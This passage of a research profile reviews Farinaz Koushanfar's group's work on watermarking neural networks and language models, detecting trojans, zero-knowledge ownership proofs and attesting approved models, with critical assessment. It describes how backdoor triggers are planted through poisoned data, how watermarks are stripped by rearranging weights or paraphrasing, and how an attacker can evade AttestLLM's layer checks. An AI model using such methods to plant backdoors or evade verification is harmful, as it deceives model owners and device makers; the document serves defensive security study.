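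To convince a court, the owner would have to disclose the matrix and the signature, much as Kahng's group had warned about chips. ZKROWNN, a later system from Koushanfar's group, uses zero-knowledge proofs to avoid that disclosure.

### How well the marks lasted

Later studies were much less favorable. In 2022 Nils Lukas and colleagues tested a range of watermarks for image classifiers, including DeepSigns, and concluded that none was robust in practice. A year later Yifan Yan and colleagues defeated nine white-box watermarks, including DeepSigns, by rearranging the inside of a network so that the owner could no longer read the signature, without changing what the network computes. Fyrbiak's group had beaten Koushanfar's chip lock in a similar way, by bypassing the secret instead of discovering it.

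Black-box marks have a different weakness. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that retraining can erase a network's learned response to its secret inputs because those inputs have so little to do with its normal task. They were proposing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the flaws of earlier schemes. But Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, a survey of more than 190 contributions, also judged that existing methods were still inadequate against attempts to remove marks or falsely claim ownership. The DeepSigns results are best read as an early demonstration on small networks. They don't show that an owner could rely on the mark against a determined thief.

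### Trojans and approved models

Koushanfar had surveyed hardware trojans in 2010, and in 2019 her group published a method for detecting trojans in neural networks. An attacker who controls part of the training data can plant a trojan by teaching the network to output a chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The network handles ordinary images normally, so a buyer who checks only its accuracy won't notice the trojan.

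DeepInspect, by Huili Chen, Cheng Fu, Jishen Zhao and Koushanfar, is meant for a buyer who has none of the clean training data. It first reconstructs substitute data from the model by adjusting artificial images until the network confidently assigns them to each class. It then trains a second network, a generator, to find a small change that pushes images from other classes into a chosen class. A trojan creates a shortcut to its target class, so the change needed is much smaller than for a normal class, and that change is a candidate for the trigger.

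Finally, DeepInspect tests whether any class is abnormally easy to reach. If nine classes need changes of 90 to 105 units and the tenth needs only 20, the tenth is suspect. DeepInspect measures how far the change for each class falls below the median, relative to the usual spread. The buyer can then retrain the network on images that contain the recovered trigger but have correct labels.

The method depends on the shortcut being unusual. If an attacker uses a large trigger or plants triggers for most of the classes, there may be no single class that stands out. The researchers also describe the method as black-box, but training the generator normally requires gradients, which show how a small change to the image would alter the output, and an ordinary online service doesn't supply them.

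DeepAttest, from the same year, protects the maker of a device more than the owner of a model. The maker writes a device-specific fingerprint into the weights of each model it approves. When someone tries to run a model, a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, extracts the fingerprint and compares it with the expected one. The device accepts the model only if they match. This resembles Koushanfar's suggestion in the 2017 interview of extending chip locks to software.

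| Purpose | Method for chips | Method for neural networks | Basis for the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove authorship | Signature in the register assignment | Signature in the activations (DeepSigns) | Rouhani and colleagues mention chip watermarks in general; the match with the 2005 method is an inference |
| Find hidden functions | Unexpected leakage current | A class that is too easy to reach (DeepInspect) | Inference from the shared idea of a trojan |
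| Control use | Active metering | Device-specific fingerprint (DeepAttest) | Koushanfar suggested the general idea to IEEE; the match with DeepAttest is an inference |
| Compute on private data | Logic-synthesis tools | Garbled neural networks (DeepSecure, XONN) | Hussain and colleagues state it directly |

The strongest link is therefore in private computing, where the group used actual chip-design tools. For watermarks, DeepSigns cites a book on chip protection by Qu and Potkonjak, Koushanfar's early collaborators, but not her own 2005 article. The two methods are similar, but that doesn't prove that one led to the other.

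### Claims to have been first

Uchida's group published its method for watermarking neural networks in 2017, a year before DeepSigns. The DeepSigns paper calls that work "the first attempt to watermark neural networks", and Wen and colleagues also call Uchida's group the pioneers. Koushanfar's page at UC San Diego nonetheless credits her with "the first method for watermarking/ tracing deep AI/LLM models". That is wrong for model watermarks alone, but the sentence also mentions generated output and attestation, so she may mean the combination.

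Although DeepSigns marks activations instead of weights, it is also based partly on the earlier approach. In a typical weight-based watermark, as Sun and colleagues formulate it, the owner multiplies selected weights by a secret matrix, applies a sigmoid and adds a penalty for wrong bits to the training. DeepSigns does the same with the class centers. Rouhani and colleagues make the narrower claim that DeepSigns was the first complete framework for both white-box and black-box use. Their comparison supports this, since each earlier scheme in it worked in only one of the two settings.

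The page also claims "the first trigger inversion methodology" for detecting poisoned models. Trigger inversion means working backward from a network to a possible trigger, as DeepInspect does. But Bolun Wang and colleagues had presented Neural Cleanse in May 2019, three months before DeepInspect appeared at a conference. Neural Cleanse reconstructed a possible trigger for each class and checked whether any was abnormally small. It needed some clean data, and DeepInspect's advance was to work without any.

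## Language models, proofs of ownership and public roles, 2020 to 2026

In her article on chip watermarks, Koushanfar suggested using zero-knowledge proofs to establish ownership without disclosing the mark. Eighteen years later, her group built such a proof for DeepSigns.

### Proving ownership without showing the mark

*ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that everyone involved can see the suspect model's weights. The owner keeps the test images, the matrix, the signature and the choice of marked layer private. The proof covers every step of DeepSigns' white-box test, from running the images through the model to counting the wrong bits, and shows that the share of wrong bits is below an agreed limit.

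To prove this without revealing the private inputs, the researchers rewrite the calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications. A trusted party runs a one-time setup for that list, which produces two keys. The owner uses the first to make the proof, and anyone with the second can check it without contacting the owner. This kind of proof works only on whole numbers, so the researchers scale up decimals and replace the sigmoid with a polynomial. They could have left the sigmoid out, because DeepSigns needs only the sign of each product. Going by their figures for a separate sigmoid circuit, that would have saved nearly a fifth of the work for one of their two test networks.

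Both networks were small, with a 32-bit signature in the first hidden layer, and each proof was 127 bytes. For the network that sorts photographs, making the proof took 11.2 seconds and checking it took 1 millisecond. For the one that reads handwritten digits, the times were 45.1 seconds and 29.4 milliseconds. The digit network's checking key was also much larger, at 16 megabytes against 35 kilobytes, because the key grows with the public input, which includes the model's weights.

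The proof has a serious gap, however, because it shows only that the person making it knows images, a matrix and a signature that fit together. A stranger could download someone else's model, use some images and a random matrix to read 32 bits from it, and claim those bits as his signature, and his proof would pass. Sheybani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the person making the proof follows the protocol, but in an ownership dispute that assumption is in doubt. To rule it out, the owner would need to publish a sealed record of the key and signature, such as a hash, before releasing the model, and then prove that the private inputs match it. ZKROWNN has no such step. It also can't help if a thief has rearranged the network so that the owner can no longer read the mark.

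Zero-knowledge proofs are also the basis of a system for training on private data. In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send a server only their proposed changes, called updates. UC San Diego credits Koushanfar with the first provably private system of this kind that resists poisoned data and backdoors. The university doesn't name the system, but the best match is *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022). Each user adds random numbers to the update, and these cancel out when the server adds up a group's updates, so the server sees group averages but no individual update. It takes the median of those averages and sets a permitted distance from it. Each user must then prove, without revealing the update, that it lies within that distance, though a harmful update that does so will still pass. The proofs also catch users who mask an update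 incorrectly or switch to a different one partway through. To save time, the server checks only a random sample of the numbers in each update. If a user has tampered with 10% of the numbers, 51 checks will find at least one altered number with a probability above 99.5%.

### Marking text and marking weights

The owner of a language model might want to trace the model itself or the text it writes. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a leaked model. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a large model online, and the head of Mistral, a French AI company, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of a business partner had leaked. A mark in the weights could help identify such a file, while a mark in the text could help a teacher find out whether a model wrote a student's essay. Some methods train a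 model so that everything it writes carries a signal, and Xu and colleagues count these as text marks because their purpose is to trace text.

Koushanfar's group developed methods for both, with Ruisi Zhang of UC San Diego as first author. *REMARK-LLM* (Zhang, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) marks text after a language model has written it. A second, smaller model takes the text and a string of bits, combines them in its internal representation and writes a slightly different version, for example with some words replaced. A third model learns to read the bits back. The researchers train these last two models together, penalizing changes in meaning and lost bits. During training they also randomly delete, add and replace words so that the mark can survive some editing.

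The main result is that REMARK-LLM fits twice as many bits into the same text as AWT, an earlier method of the same type. Under attack, its average AUC was 0.85. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.85 is useful for estimating how much of a large collection came from a model, but it is weak evidence that a particular student used one.

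*EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) watermarks the weights of language models compressed to run on phones and other small devices. Compression rounds each weight to a small whole number, typically of 4 or 8 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden signal. EmMark adds or subtracts 1 from a weight for each bit of the signature. A change of 1 matters less to a weight of 5 than to a weight of 1, so the method gives priority to large weights, except those already at the end of the scale. It also gives priority to weights in the most active parts of the network, where a thief can't make many changes without damaging the model. The final positions are chosen from the best candidates using a secret random seed. To read the watermark, the owner subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights at those positions.

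Zhang and Koushanfar recovered every bit of the watermark from models with 125 million to 70 billion weights, with no average loss in quality. For a layer carrying 40 bits, they put the probability of a chance match at 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The choice of positions mattered most for 4-bit models. When the researchers placed the watermark at random positions, one model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, nearly doubled from 14.6 to 27.9.

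EmMark assumes that a thief can't fine-tune the compressed weights directly, but a thief could convert them back to higher precision, train the model further and compress it again. EmMark also depends on each weight staying in its original position. A thief could reorder the units in a layer and adjust the next layer to match, which would scramble the signature without changing the model's answers. The owner could probably undo a simple reordering by comparing the weights with the original, but the paper's list of attacks doesn't include reordering.

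### Marking code

Computer code is harder to mark than prose because a careless change can stop it from running. When the researchers applied REMARK-LLM to code, none of the marked programs passed their tests. In *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design*, Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025) therefore use only changes that should not break the code. Their system, RoSeMary, can rename a variable, turn a "for" loop into a "while" loop, or merge two nested conditions into one. A neural network chooses the combination of changes that encodes a four-bit signature in each function, and a second network reads it back.

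On three sets of Python problems, 95% to 98% of the marked programs still passed their tests, and the AUC was 0.97. The false-alarm rate was 5% to 6%, close to the one-in-16 probability that an unmarked function will match a four-bit signature by chance.

A perfect match on a single function has a 6.25% probability of happening by chance, so it isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Zhang and colleagues say it is, but their lower figure comes from a bell-curve approximation that doesn't work for so few bits. Several functions together give much stronger evidence. For five functions with 20 bits in all, the probability that at least 19 bits match by chance is about 2 in 100,000, if the bits are independent.

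But the marks are harder to detect after another language model rewrites the code. When Qwen2.5-Coder refactored the Python functions, the AUC fell to 0.73. When a different model rewrote the Java functions, it fell to 0.64, and a test that required only three of the four bits to match caught 54% of the marked functions but also flagged 30% of the unmarked ones. The paper describes this as strong robustness, which is hard to accept because a thief can have the code rewritten with one request to a freely available model.

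RoSeMary also lets the owner prove in zero knowledge that a piece of code carries the signature. The 17-kilobyte proof takes 7.2 seconds to generate and 119 milliseconds to check. Secrecy is especially useful because code has few good places for a replacement signature. But four bits allow only 16 signatures, so most of the protection comes from keeping the decoder private. Checking a 16-bit signature took no longer in tests, so the proof is no reason to limit signatures to four bits.

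RoSeMary has a different form of the gap in ZKROWNN. It fixes the decoder in advance but not the signature, so a dishonest owner could run the decoder on code that a human wrote, take whatever signature comes out, and prove that it matches. Zhang and colleagues consider forgery by outsiders who don't have the decoder, but not by the owner.

### Letting only approved models run

The group returned to the problem of stopping a device from running something its maker has not approved, which is closer to its work on chip locks. DeepAttest had done this for small neural networks in 2019. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models with billions of weights, which don't fit into the protected area of a phone's processor.

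They solve this by checking a few layers at a time. The maker puts an average of 20 signature bits into each layer's activations, much as DeepSigns does, and stores encrypted sample inputs for every layer. While the model runs, the protected area regularly picks some layers at random, copies them in, runs the sample inputs through them and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device blocks the model.

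An attacker who changes t of the model's n layers escapes r rounds of checking, each covering k layers, with probability

P(escape) = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]^r,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. For a 36-layer model with four altered layers and four checked per round, the attacker has a 61% chance of escaping one round but only a 0.7% chance of escaping ten. Ten rounds correspond to a conversation of about 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the attacker has altered only one layer, the chance of escaping ten rounds is still 31%, and the device would need a longer conversation to detect it reliably.

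On six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, every marked layer passed. Checking added an average of 8% to 9% to the time per token, whereas running the whole model inside the protected area would have added more than 470%. The unmarked versions failed, as they should, but they matched 55% to 81% of the bits, when guessing would give 50%. This is probably because training adjusts the secret matrices as well as the model, so some of the signature ends up in the matrices. The gap between an approved model and its unmarked original is therefore narrower than one would expect from 20 bits per layer.

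The researchers also assume that the device's operating system is trustworthy. Their example attacker is a reseller with access to the device, who could well try to tamper with the operating system first. They rely on startup checks to prevent this.

### Whether the marks are ready for use

In *SoK*, Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether watermarks in a language model's output can expose a competitor who trains a copy on that output. The watermarks made the output easier to recognize, but the researchers concluded that they were not ready for deployment, mainly because they made the models less useful. How much less depended on the watermark and the model. The researchers also report that OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but decided not to use it, partly because feedback suggested that people might use the service less.

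According to Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, Google's SynthID has marked more than ten billion pieces of content, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make synthetic text detectable.

VOW builds on the most common type of text mark. At each step, a secret key and the preceding words determine which words in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and the model chooses green words more often. The detector counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and a count of about 130 or more would occur by chance in only one of 100,000 texts. At that false-alarm rate, VOW detected 99.4% of marked texts of this length. But paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme Luan and colleagues tested, and they conclude that such marks are useful mainly for text that hasn't been rewritten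 much.

REMARK-LLM and RoSeMary can label text or code for people who have no reason to hide where it came from, but they can't be relied on against someone who does. This doesn't directly apply to EmMark, because a thief would have to change the model, not just its output, to remove the mark. The closest evidence on EmMark is discouraging, since earlier white-box marks such as DeepSigns were defeated.

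VOW also requires the provider to publish a signed record that fixes the key and the rules of the test before marking anything. The same step could close the gap in Koushanfar's ownership proofs, because an owner who had fixed a signature in such a record could not invent one later to fit someone else's model.

### Honors

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made Koushanfar a fellow in 2019, and the Association for Computing Machinery did the same in 2022. The National Academy of Inventors elected her to its 2024 class. The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected her to its 2025 class, which her research group, the ACES Lab, announced in March 2026. In August 2024 she became the first holder of the Siavouche Nemat-Nasser Endowed Chair at UC San Diego's engineering school.

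Her early honors were for locking and identifying chips, but UC San Diego's descriptions of her work now give much more space to AI. Its announcement of the inventors' fellowship lists eight achievements, starting with the chip locks. The other seven are all about machine learning, including the ownership proof and two hardware accelerators for neural networks. Its AAAS announcement introduces her as an expert in making "computing and artificial intelligence (AI) systems more secure" before it mentions chips.

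The inventors' announcement also makes a more cautious claim about watermarks than her own web page does. It credits her with a method that resists several known kinds of attack, but not with the first method for marking neural networks.

### Public roles

In December 2020 Intel chose Koushanfar to lead one of the first nine projects at its Private AI Collaborative Research Institute, according to MICS, the center she co-directs. In her most prominent policy role, she and Patrick McDaniel, another computer security researcher, led a ten-year review of Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, the National Science Foundation's research program on security and privacy. The ACES Lab calls it a billion-dollar program and said in March 2023 that the two had co-written a report for decision makers in Congress.

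Koushanfar was a program co-chair of the 2024 ACM conference on wireless and mobile security in Seoul. In February 2025 she chaired a workshop at UC San Diego on secure AI for health, defense and other uses, and in March 2026 she gave a keynote at a conference on running AI on small devices.

Her work for Chainlink Labs goes back to at least April 2021, when she co-wrote *Chainlink 2.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021), a plan for networks of computers that supply blockchains with outside data. According to the paper, she took part as an advisor to the company, separately from her university post. Chainlink Labs calls her a technical advisor in *We're innovating the inevitable* and lists her on its research page, *Inventing the onchain future*.
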